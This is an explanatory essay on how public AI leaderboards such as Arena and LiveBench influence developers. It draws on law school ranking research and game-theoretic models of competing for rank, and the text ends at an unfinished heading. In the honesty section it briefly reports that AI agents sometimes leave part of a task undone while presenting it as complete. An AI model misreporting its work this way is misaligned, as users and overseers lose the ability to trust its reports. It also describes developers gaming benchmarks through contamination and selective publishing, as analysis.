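# How public leaderboards reshape what AI developers optimise for

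## What AI leaderboards measure and who uses them

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by test scores or by users' votes. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Research groups and companies run the lists, and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller developers cite the results. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) traces ranked contests in language research back to the 1990s, when the readers were mostly other researchers. Today a change at the top of a leaderboard makes the news, which gives developers a reason to care about their rank and may affect how they build their models.

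### Three types of leaderboard

The oldest type of leaderboard ranks models by their score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. LiveBench 2.0, which the company Abacus AI runs, is a current example. Its seven groups of tasks include coding, browser use and research. In *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*, Faisal (2026) reported in November that Gemini 4 Neon led with 87.4%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, tied at 84.9%. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat.

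Voting leaderboards rank models by people's choices between two answers. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. On 22 November 2026, its Text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points (Arena, 2026).

A composite index combines the results of many tests into one number. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, builds its Intelligence Index v5 from nine tests. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October with a score of 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), although it came first on only four of the nine. It trailed at least three rivals on a test of office-style knowledge work. Whoever builds an index chooses which tests to include and how much each counts, and different choices could produce a different winner.

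A model's rank can also differ between leaderboards. On the day Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth on Arena's Text list, it led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points. The index ranks models using sessions in which they do programming work.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor to Arena types any question and receives answers from two unnamed models, side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie, or votes that both are bad, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking.

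To turn millions of such choices into one list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every AI model a single score and assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one beats the other. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, write it with natural exponentials. On the scale that Arena publishes, which follows chess ratings, the chance that model A beats model B is

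$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 1,527 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks eighth with 1,502. With a 25-point gap, Carbon's expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−25/400)), or about 0.54. Voters should therefore prefer its answer about 54 times in 100, counting a tie as half a win, which is only four more than a coin toss would give. Between first and second place, 7 points apart, the figure is 51 in 100. A larger gap gives a clearer advantage, and Carbon should win about 78 times in 100 against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

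Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one, because the strong opponent's other results have pushed its own score up. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would change nothing. Arena started in 2023 with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates a player's rating after every game. It switched to maximum likelihood that December, explaining that a chess player's strength changes over time while most AI models stay fixed after release, so the order of the votes should not matter.

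Every score also has a margin of error, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst place the model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. Arena counts two models as tied if their spreads overlap, and many of the differently ranked models at the top of the list are tied in this way.

A Bradley–Terry score ranks a model relative to others but does not measure whether any of them is good enough. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. This supports ranking by comparison, since the rankings seem to hold steady as people's standards rise,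 but it also means that people can become less satisfied with a model while its rank stays the same.

### Who reads leaderboards and what a high rank is worth

Buyers have the most obvious use for a ranking, which is to help them choose a model. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports interviews with 18 data scientists, managers, policymakers and others at the City of Amsterdam about how they choose language models. They struggled to connect a leaderboard score with what the model would do for their own project. Even so, they said that raw scores would make them more inclined to take the top model, and so to pass over others that might work equally well and fit the city's values better.

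Researchers seem to rely less on leaderboards. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, mostly doctoral students. Five had barely heard of language-model leaderboards, and seven chose their models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Those who knew the rankings distrusted them but still used them as a rough guide. The specialists in language processing, whose field produces the benchmarks, were the ones under pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked model. Eight people recruited through one Canadian university and its contacts cannot represent the whole profession, but the interviews suggest that not everyone picks a model from a leaderboard.

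Journalists report even small changes of rank as news. In mid-November, 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly column on a Chinese news portal, said in its headline that Gemini 4 Carbon had stormed to the top of Arena. The article explained that Carbon's 4-point lead was within the margin of error and that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not absolute ability. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), another Chinese report, counted two changes of leader in under two months.

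A developer can get this attention before most potential customers can try its product. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index in September, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) declared Google "back as one of the top three labs". Only selected users had access to Argon at the time.

It is harder to tell how much of this turns into money. A high place does not by itself let a developer charge more. In Arena's November list, Carbon in first place cost $8 per million tokens (the word fragments in which developers bill usage), while Claude Fable 5.1 in ninth cost $40. Google's 50% launch discount is too small to explain this fivefold difference. Developers probably benefit more from being noticed and shortlisted. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that investors valued Arena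 itself at $1.7 billion in January 2026. The valuation is evidence that investors see a business in ranking models, but it does not show whether they also favour the developers who rank high.

Developers read leaderboards too, and Arena sells them evaluations. They also put unreleased models on the site under code names, and Arena tells voters that their choices can "directly influence which models move forward". Arena has an interest in saying this, but if it is right, votes affect which model a company releases as well as how the public sees it afterwards.

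### Why a model can rank high without being honest or reliable

Honesty here means that a model does not make claims it has reason to think are false and does not misreport its own work. Arena's staff have described a clear failure of honesty in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent sometimes leaves part of a job undone but presents the result as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". Reliability means being right consistently, both when a question is repeated and when its wording changes slightly. A model can have one quality without the other. For example, it might give erratic answers but flag them as uncertain, or it might nearly always be right but falsely claim to have checked its answers.

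An average score can hide unreliability. Suppose one model always answers the same 80 questions in a 100-question test correctly and always fails the other 20, while a second has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Both have an expected score of 80. Users can learn what to trust the first model with, but the second might get any question wrong on any attempt.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue in economic terms that people who use a model benefit from many of its properties, such as accuracy, low cost, fairness and robustness to unusual inputs, while a typical leaderboard ranks models only by their performance on the test data. Work on robustness therefore improves a developer's rank only if it raises the test score enough to overtake another model. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite the question-answering systems of the late 2010s, which could not reliably decline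 to answer when a question had no answer. Researchers had to build a new version of the benchmark, SQuAD 2.0, before that weakness affected the scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim only that the ranking gives developers no incentive to avoid brittle models, not that it pushes developers towards them.

Rankings based on votes are limited by what voters can judge. Someone who asks a question usually does not know the answer and may have no quick way to tell a correct reply from a confident but false one, though they can see its length and layout at once. To separate style from substance, Arena's founders at the research group LMSYS published a version of the ranking that adjusts for answer length, headers, bold type and lists (LMSYS, 2024). Votes do track quality to a fair degree, since Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with experts' judgments, but they can still be wrong on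 questions where answers take effort to check.

Averaging over voters adds a further difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes that each AI model has one quality score that holds for everybody. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, a to f. Sixty percent of users rank them in that order and 40% in the reverse order. The method puts f last, although 40% of users like it best. If those users were the ones who verify what they are told, the most truthful model could finish last. Rare uses also have little effect on the ranking. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that queries in the database language SQL make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so a model that was hopeless at them would lose very little.

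### Four ways to rise

A developer who wants a higher place can get it by any of these routes:

- Improve the model generally. It gets better at tasks on and off the test, and the score rises as a by-product.
- Train on the test task, which means preparing the model for a benchmark's kind of question without using its actual questions. For a multiple-choice exam this could be practice on thousands of similar exams; for a voting leaderboard, practice in the style of answer that voters like.
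- Train on the test set, the benchmark's own questions. This can be deliberate, or it can happen by accident when the questions have spread across the web pages from which the model learns. Researchers also call it contamination. It was one of the reasons that Chiang and colleagues gave for building Arena, where users supply fresh questions.
- Publish only favourable results. The model stays as it is, and the public sees the flattering scores. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a large benchmark ranking that closed in March 2025, tried to discourage this by making every submitted result public and permanent, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) lets developers test several unreleased variants and see the results privately, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines critically.

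Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality that the score is supposed to measure. Training on the test set and publishing selectively both fit that description, at least in their effect. Training on the test task is harder to classify because it depends on whether the skill carries over to work outside the test, which can't be determined from the score alone. Drilling a model on realistic programming problems because a coding benchmark contains them will probably make it better at programming, but drilling it on the quirks of a multiple-choice format may teach it nothing useful.

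Luck can also raise a model's rank. A benchmark samples a limited number of tasks, so each score depends partly on chance, and the top-ranked model is more likely than most to have been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and warns that firms that choose by raw rank will overestimate the performance of the models they buy.

### Did the ranking cause the work?

Developers would try to improve their models even if no leaderboard existed, because they have customers to win and their staff want to build better systems. A rising score is to be expected either way, so it does not by itself show that the ranking caused the work.

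Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher on the Intelligence Index than Google's previous large model. Artificial Analysis attributed the gain partly to fewer hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Google may have worked on hallucinations because they lowered its scores on indexes like this one, or because customers complained about them, in which case it would have made the change anyway. Readers can't tell from the published score which reason applied.

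Developers' progress can also make a leaderboard obsolete. The operators of the Open LLM Leaderboard closed it because models had improved at reasoning and at acting as agents, abilities that its six benchmarks did not test. When new tests and new abilities appear together, it takes some care to establish which came first.

To judge whether a leaderboard influenced a developer, researchers need some idea of what the developer would have done without it. Evidence could include scores that rise on the leaderboard's tasks but stay flat on similar tasks outside it, developers changing course soon after an operator changes its rules, or interviews in which developers explain why they chose a project. Researchers can also train one copy of a model to win votes, leave another unchanged, and compare the two.

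## How law schools and other ranked organisations reacted

Long before chatbot rankings existed, sociologists had the same difficulty separating a ranking's influence from an organisation's ordinary ambition. Their most detailed case is US law schools, which *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked annually since 1990. The schools had always wanted strong students and employed graduates, so researchers had to find out what the schools did differently once a magazine scored them on both.

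### What the law schools changed

*Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the main account of how law schools reacted to rankings. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone measures them. The evidence came mostly from interviews. *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006) reports 135 of them, with deans, admissions and careers staff, and professors at more than 50 schools. Interviews can show how a ranking influences a decision, but they are weaker evidence of how often it does. *U.S. News* ranked every accredited law school, so there was no unranked group for comparison, and an administrator who had cut scholarships for poorer students might have blamed the rankings because it was convenient.

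Espeland and Sauder argued that rankings change behaviour through two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that comes true because people act on it. Suppose a school drops a tier because of random variation in its figures. Good applicants and employers go elsewhere, and after a few years the school really is weaker. An administrator whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third described this "vicious cycle".

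The other mechanism is commensuration, which means turning different qualities into one number so that people can compare them. In the early 2000s the *U.S. News* formula gave 40% of the weight to reputation surveys, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to faculty resources. The number of books in the library counted for 0.75%. These weights don't follow from anything about legal education, but in the ranking, a school that trained local public defenders and a school that trained future judges differed only in their scores. Good teaching earned no points unless it improved one of the measured figures.

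Law schools reacted by moving money, redefining jobs and manipulating the figures. Espeland and Sauder (2009) report in *Rating the Rankings* that many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures for academics who might fill in the reputation survey. Most administrators admitted that they rarely read the brochures they received, and one dean put them straight into the recycling. Schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores on the law school admission test (LSAT), because the ranking formula counted the entering class's scores.

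Careers offices are the clearest example of redefined work. Their staff spent much more time tracking down every graduate's job status, and less time counselling students and contacting employers. Some felt torn over whether to advise a student to wait for a better job or to take the first offer and count as "employed" on the reporting date.

Some law schools made themselves look more selective by moving admitted students with low LSAT scores into part-time or night programmes. Others briefly hired their own unemployed graduates. Undergraduate colleges used similar tactics, and one offered new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher in exchange for a $1 donation, to raise the share of alumni who gave.

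Organisations can often satisfy outsiders by setting up an office and filing reports while otherwise carrying on as before, which sociologists call decoupling. In *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), Sauder and Espeland argued that law schools could not shield their daily work in this way. Applicants, employers and university trustees could all see a school's rank. Because a rank is relative, a school could also fall without getting any worse, so its staff had to keep watching its competitors. Over time, they began to judge their own work by the ranking. One dean told Sauder and Espeland, "Almost everything we do now is prefaced by, 'How will this affect our ranking?'"

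Few deans believed in the ranking, even as they worked to raise their schools' positions in it. In 2003, 178 of the 186 deans of accredited schools signed a letter warning applicants about it. A minority welcomed it, and one of them recalled that in the past "a dean could pontificate about how great his program was" when there was no number to check the claim against. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin went further and argued that a ranking can be valuable even if it is inaccurate, as long as it helps the best students and the best employers find each other. Some of the schools' reactions may also have improved what they offered students, since a careers office that knows where every graduate works could use the information to help the next class.

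### How far a change of rank moved students

The deans' fears assumed that applicants paid attention to the rankings. Sauder and Lancaster tested this with admissions data from 1996 to 2003, comparing each school with itself over time to remove the influence of anything constant about it, such as its location. Among the top 50, each place gained brought about 19 more applications, raised the share of applicants with LSAT scores of 160 or above by 0.13 percentage points, and raised the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Tuition hardly changed with rank, just as first place on Arena does not by itself let a developer charge more.

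Moving one place therefore made little difference, but schools could move many places at once. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 list, and its applications dropped by nearly 20% the following year, compared with an average drop of 9% at top-tier schools. The number of applicants with high LSAT scores fell from 614 to 444. Smaller moves were routine. About 68% of the top 50 changed rank each year, largely because schools in the middle of the distribution had almost the same score, as many of the leading models on Arena do.

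Sauder and Lancaster also found signs of the self-fulfilling prophecy. Each extra percentage point of high-scoring applicants raised a school's later rank by about half a place. By their two estimates, a school that fell 20 places would lose 20 × 0.13 = 2.6 percentage points of high-scoring applicants, and then about 1.3 more places. The spiral through this channel is therefore real but fades quickly. Donors, employers and professors may have reacted too, but the study did not measure their reactions. Its method also cannot rule out that some schools really got better or worse in ways that both the magazine and the applicants noticed.

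More recent data point the other way. Frye and Ryan (2025), in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, ranked law schools by the test scores and grades of the students who enrolled, using data from 2014 to 2023. They found that a school that rose in *U.S. News* generally didn't enrol a stronger class the next year. For the rank changes from 2014–15 to 2020–21, the correlations lay between −0.12 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Frye and Ryan conclude that applicants now have better sources of information and that law schools can safely ignore the ranking.

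That conclusion seems too strong. When yearly changes are mostly noise, as many of these were, the correlation between them will be close to zero even if applicants care a good deal about a school's general standing. Frye and Ryan had earlier found that students' choices and the *U.S. News* list broadly agreed. They also acknowledge that deans may reshape the entering class after a bad year. A school worried about its fall in rank might spend more on scholarships for high scorers, which could make its next class stronger. Either this or indifference among applicants could explain the data.

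### Why organisations in one field come to resemble each other

One might expect law schools that chase the same formula to become more alike. Before the rankings began, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell called such convergence institutional isomorphism and described three routes to it in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983).

- Coercive: an organisation gives in to pressure from those it depends on, such as governments or funders. One law dean described trustees and alumni who threatened to withhold money after a fall in the ranking.
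- Mimetic: an organisation that is unsure what works copies others that seem successful. The brochures may be an example, since deans kept sending them despite throwing away everyone else's.
- Normative: professionals who trained in the same places, read the same journals and move between employers bring the same ideas about good practice with them.

DiMaggio and Powell were not writing about rankings, and all three routes can operate without one. A ranking can strengthen the coercive route by giving trustees a number to complain about, and the mimetic route by showing organisations which others to copy. But organisations can also become similar because they hire from the same graduate programmes, so similarity alone is weak evidence that a ranking caused it.

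A ranking can also leave room for schools to differ. Frye and Ryan found in earlier work that law schools with a religious affiliation or a strong ideological identity tended to attract better-qualified students than their *U.S. News* rank would predict. Some applicants wanted a sympathetic environment more than prestige, which gave those schools a reason not to imitate Yale.

### How Campbell's and Goodhart's laws differ from reactivity

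Writers on AI benchmarks often explain gaming with two older "laws", one of which comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell. He argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which can be a good guide to what pupils know under normal teaching but lose that value once teachers aim at the test.

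In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Reactivity is broader than either law, because it covers any change of behaviour that measurement causes, including good ones. The employment rate of law graduates illustrates the differences:

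- A school teaches more practical skills because the formula counts jobs, and more of its graduates find good ones. This is reactivity, but the measure still works.
- A school hires its own graduates until the reporting date. The employment rate no longer tells applicants much about their prospects, which is the failure that Goodhart's law describes.
- Careers staff chase data instead of advising students. Even if every figure is accurate, the service has got worse, and Campbell's law covers this damage as well as the corruption of the figure.

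In the same way, an AI developer that works on programming because a leaderboard tests it is responding to the leaderboard without gaming it, as long as customers get better code. Both laws describe tendencies and do not predict how large the damage will be, so a benchmark that developers optimise for may still provide useful information.

### What happened when schools resisted

Protests had little effect at first. In 2007, 12 colleges refused to complete the *U.S. News* reputation survey and 19 liberal arts colleges promised not to use the ranking in their publicity, but the magazine continued to publish it.

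The largest revolt began on 16 November 2022, when Yale Law School, which had come first every year, announced that it would stop taking part in the U.S. News rankings. In *Why Yale Law School Is Leaving the U.S. News & World Report*, its dean, Gerken (2022), wrote that Yale had invested in programmes that improved the school but lowered its scores. She objected most to the weight on median test scores and grades, about a fifth of the total. According to The Washington Times (2022), Gerken said this weighting pushed schools to overlook promising applicants who could not afford expensive test preparation. Harvard withdrew on the same day, as reported in *Yale, Harvard Law Schools Dump U.S. News School Rankings* (Hurtado and Maglione, 2022). By 10 February, TaxProf Blog, a site on legal education, had counted 42 schools that had withdrawn, and Lat, in *The New U.S. News Rankings*, puts the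 eventual number above 60.

*U.S. News* agreed to change its formula within seven weeks. In a letter to deans on 2 January 2023, it promised to give less weight to reputation and more to employment and the bar exam, which graduates must pass to practise. ABA Journal's *US News changes its rankings system amid boycotts* reports that it would also give full weight to certain long-term, school-funded fellowships. Yale had used such fellowships to support graduates in public-interest work. TaxProf Blog's *Methodology Changes In The New 2024 U.S. News Law School Rankings* (2023) lists the final weights, which show large changes.

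| Part of the score | 2023 edition | 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Student outcomes, total | 26% | 58% |
| – employed ten months after graduation | 14% | 33% |
| – passed the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| – passed the bar exam within two years | not counted | 7% |
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity, including test scores and grades | 21% | 10% |
| Faculty, library and other resources | 13% | 7% |

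The schools could change the formula but not remove themselves from the list. Higher Ed Dive reported that *U.S. News* based the new ranking on figures that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already makes public. Lat points out in *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren't Useful Anymore to Applicants* that since the overhaul, everything except the reputation surveys has come from public information. The revolt therefore left the magazine less dependent on the schools' cooperation.

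The schools that had withdrawn still cared about their place. *U.S. News* delayed publication in April 2023 because of an "unprecedented number of inquiries", some from schools that were supposedly boycotting the rankings, according to headlines gathered in TaxProf Blog's *The US News Law School Rankings Say Hello to the New T14* (2023). When the list appeared in May, the top ten had moved little, but 14 schools below them had risen significantly, as ABA Journal reported in *Following methodology changes for US News rankings*. Those rises came from the new methodology, since the schools had had only a few months to change anything.

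There is little evidence on how schools behaved under the new formula. Frye and Ryan say their data end too early to assess the formula fully. In principle, schools now have more reason to teach for the bar exam and to help graduates find work, which most students would welcome. They also have more reason to game the employment figures. The old pressure to admit applicants with high LSAT scores may also return, because those students tend to pass the bar exam.

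### Five predictions for AI developers

If AI developers react to leaderboards as law schools reacted to *U.S. News*, researchers should find five things.

1. Developers move effort to the abilities that leaderboards rank, as law schools moved scholarships to applicants with high LSAT scores. The best evidence would be a change in a developer's priorities soon after an operator adds or drops a test. If priorities stay the same through such changes, the prediction fails.
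2. Some developers game the scores. Their models would then do better on a public benchmark than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, or the published results would look better than the full set of results from which the developer chose them.
3. Developers converge. Since they may come to resemble each other for other reasons, including a shared pool of researchers, the useful comparison is between abilities. Models should grow alike faster in what leaderboards rank than in what they leave out, which later evidence from score histories can help to test.
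4. Developers neglect qualities that no leaderboard ranks. Need-based scholarships lost out in this way at law schools, and honesty and reliability could do so in AI. Neglect here is relative. A model may still become more honest each year, only more slowly than it would have if the developer had not been chasing other scores.
5. Developers who distrust a ranking chase it anyway. They might criticise a leaderboard's method and still put their place on it in a launch announcement, or prepare a special version of a model for it.

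These predictions can come true separately. A developer could move all its effort to ranked abilities without gaming any score, and gaming could be common even if honesty improved. Reactivity also does not imply that models get worse. If an operator ranked models accurately by honesty, the same theory implies that developers would work on it.

### Where the comparison with law schools breaks down

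Law schools faced one dominant ranking, while AI developers face many. Business schools are a closer match, because half a dozen or so prominent publications rank them. Espeland and Sauder report that business schools kept more autonomy than law schools did. Because the lists disagreed, a school's standing was ambiguous and a random fall on one list mattered less. Each school could also build its reputation around the list that suited it. Similarly, an AI developer whose model ranks eighth for general conversation and first for programming can build its reputation around the programming ranking.

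Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) describes a study of business school applicants by a researcher named Moos, who looked for combinations of results that went with high or low student interest. The study covered 13 evaluations: seven rankings of MBA programmes, three accreditations and three rankings of whole institutions. Five combinations went with more interest and one with less. In GMAC's *3 things your school should do to perform best across rankings*, Moos concludes that no single evaluation "made or broke student interest". If customers choose AI models in a similar way, a developer can do badly on some leaderboards and still attract them.

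Organisations still care about rankings when there are several of them, however. A 1996 study by Kimberly Elsbach and Roderick Kramer, which Sauder and Lancaster cite, found that even small changes in business school rankings caused identity crises inside the schools. And having several rankings protects a neglected quality only if at least one of them measures it. If most AI leaderboards test reasoning and programming, a developer that can choose among ten of them still won't improve its rank by making its model answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

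AI developers also decide which scores to publish. Law schools have much less control, because their bar results and employment figures are public. Business schools are again more similar to AI developers, since each can choose from many rankings for its publicity. Luca and Smith studied the rankings shown on 240 schools' websites, and argue in *Strategic Disclosure* that schools have an incentive to be strategic about what they disclose. Being able to choose makes a poor score less damaging, so it should weaken the pressure to improve on every test. Developers lose this choice when a leaderboard's operator runs the tests. Anyone can buy access to most models after release, so a developer that dislikes a leaderboard can't leave it, just as Yale couldn't leave *U.S. News*.

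Customers also limit how much an AI developer can gain by gaming benchmarks. A law school learns slowly whether its teaching was any good, and its students rarely enrol a second time, but an AI developer can see within days whether people use a new model, complain about it or move to a competitor. A model that wins on a benchmark but fails at ordinary work should lose business. Customers will notice code that does not run, but they may miss a confident false statement for the same reasons that voters on Arena do.

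The self-fulfilling prophecy is probably weaker in AI. A law school's rank affected who applied, and the quality of those applicants counted directly towards its next score. Reputation surveys were a second possible loop, because the people who filled them in had seen the previous year's list. However, a 2001 study by Richard Schmalbeck found that a fall in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year. A benchmark has no such input, because a model's customers do not affect how well it answers the questions. Arena's blind voting should also keep a developer's fame from influencing the result. High rank could still help a developer attract money, staff and users, and so build a better model later, but that effect would take longer and depend on many other things.

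Another difference suggests that the law school evidence understates how much leaderboards can affect AI developers. A dean who wanted a higher rank had to persuade applicants, professors and employers to behave differently, and then wait a year for the next list. An AI developer can train a model directly on tasks like those in a benchmark, measure the score the same day and try again. If voters on a leaderboard favour a certain style of answer, the developer can make the model use that style in every reply. Developers may be freer than law schools to ignore any one ranking, but those that pursue one can reshape their product around it much faster and more completely.

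## Mathematical models of developers competing for rank

Several groups of economists and computer scientists have modelled how an AI developer would respond to a leaderboard if it cared only about its own payoff. These models can show that a ranking gives developers a reason to chase scores, even if nobody sets out to cheat. They don't show that any company did so, because a real company may misjudge what a rank is worth, worry about its reputation, or lack the staff to prepare for one more benchmark.

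### A game with hidden quality

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat the contest over a single benchmark as a game. The developers know the true quality, $\theta$, of one another's AI models, but the operator does not. The game has four steps:

1. The operator announces how it will test the models.
2. All developers decide at the same moment how much effort, $e$, to spend on training their models for this benchmark. The effort raises a model's score but not its quality.
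3. The operator tests the models and ranks them by score.
4. Each developer collects a reward for its rank, such as publicity or new customers, and pays for its effort.

Developer $i$'s payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(v_i)} - c(e_i), \qquad v_i = v(\theta_i,\ \Delta + e_i)$$

where $R$ is the reward for the rank, $c(e_i)$ the cost of the effort and $v_i$ the score. $\Delta$ is any training that the operator itself gives every model before the test. On an ordinary benchmark it is zero.

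Chen and colleagues make three assumptions about scores. First, the better model scores higher at equal effort. Second, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, and the score approaches a ceiling. Third, a weaker model needs more effort than a stronger one to reach the same score, and this difference does not shrink as the target score rises. They also assume that the cost of effort rises at least in proportion to the effort.

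An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no developer can gain by changing only its own effort. Chen and colleagues prove that any stable outcome ranks the models by quality. Suppose a weaker model ranked above a stronger one. The weaker model's developer must have found the higher rank worth the extra effort. The stronger model's developer could take that rank with no more extra effort, so it would want to, and the outcome would not be stable.

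The difficulty is that a stable outcome often doesn't exist. In any stable outcome, the developer in last place spends nothing, because effort that leaves it last is wasted money. The developer just above it then needs no effort to stay ahead, and the same reasoning continues to the top of the list. So the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody trains for the benchmark. It breaks down if any developer can overtake the one directly above for less than the difference in reward:

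$$c(\text{effort needed to overtake}) < R_{r-1} - R_r$$

where $r$ is the developer's current rank. A single pair of close rivals is enough. The proof covers only definite choices of effort, and a stable pattern might still exist if developers chose at random.

### Two developers who never settle

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Developer A's model has a quality of 70 and developer B's has a quality of 68. A model's score is its quality plus a bonus for benchmark training. The bonus is capped at 10 points, and each week of training closes half the remaining gap, so the bonus is 5 points after one week, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three. First place is worth $10 million, second place is worth $4 million, and a week of training costs $1 million.

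If neither developer trains, A leads 70 to 68. B can train for a week, score 73 and take first place, which leaves it with $9 million instead of $4 million. The table shows each developer's best reply to the other's latest choice.

| Latest choice | A's score | B's score | Leader | Payoff to the developer that chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B trains for 1 week | 70 | 73 | B | $9 million |
| A trains for 1 week | 75 | 73 | A | $9 million |
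| B trains for 2 weeks | 75 | 75.5 | B | $8 million |
| A trains for 2 weeks | 77.5 | 75.5 | A | $8 million |
| B trains for 5 weeks | 77.5 | 77.7 | B | $5 million |
| A trains for 3 weeks | 78.75 | 77.7 | A | $7 million |
| B stops training | 78.75 | 68 | A | $4 million |
| A stops training | 70 | 68 | A | $10 million |

Three weeks of training raises A's score above 78, the most B's model can reach. B gives up, A no longer needs to train, and both return to where they started. B's model is weaker but leads at three of the eight steps, so a buyer who checked the leaderboard at one of them would choose the wrong model.

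Overtaking a rival costs little when scores are close, so Chen and colleagues expect the worst trouble on old benchmarks that every leading model nearly masters and on very hard new ones where all of them do badly. Developers also have less reason to overtake when the gap in rewards is small. If second place in the example were worth $9.5 million, a week of training would cost more than it could gain, and neither developer would pay for it. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) show in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* that a stable outcome can also exist when developers gain smoothly from each extra win and can work on several abilities.

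How much real AI developers gain from a higher rank is an open question. Sauder and Lancaster could estimate how many applications a higher rank brought law schools, but Chen and colleagues have no such estimate for AI and assume a reward. Their claim that current benchmarks generally have no stable outcome therefore holds only if overtaking a rival takes little effort compared with the reward for a higher rank.

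### Training every model before the test

Chen and colleagues' remedy is tune-before-test, in which the operator trains every model on the same task data before running the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) had proposed the method to correct for training on the test task, which they argued could explain why one family of models seemed better than another. Chen and colleagues add that the method changes developers' incentives, because it uses up the easy gains before developers can exploit them.

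Suppose the operator gives both models in the example two weeks of training, so that A scores 77.5 and B scores 75.5. B now needs three more weeks to overtake A, up from one, but a reward gap of $6 million still makes that worthwhile. If the operator gives both models three weeks, A scores 78.75, which B cannot reach however long it trains. Neither developer then has a reason to add more training, and the ranking is correct.

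Chen and colleagues estimated how much tuning a real benchmark might need by training five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. They used a model's size as a stand-in for its quality and fitted a curve to each model's progress over 3,000 training steps of eight examples each. According to these curves, a developer could change the ranking of untuned models with 18 extra steps. If every model had already been tuned for 3,000 steps, the developer would need at least 384,668 more.

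The second figure is an extrapolation to more than a hundred times the range of the data, so a small error in a curve could change it a lot. The direction is more secure, since the diminishing returns are visible in the data. Chen and colleagues found that their assumptions largely held on eight other benchmarks, with a few anomalies. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, further training could not make a smaller model catch up with a larger one, so there was no reason to game the ranking. They argue that competing companies' models are closer in quality than five sizes of one model, which seems right. But competing companies also prepare their models differently, which a comparison within one family leaves out.

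### One quality, and access to every model

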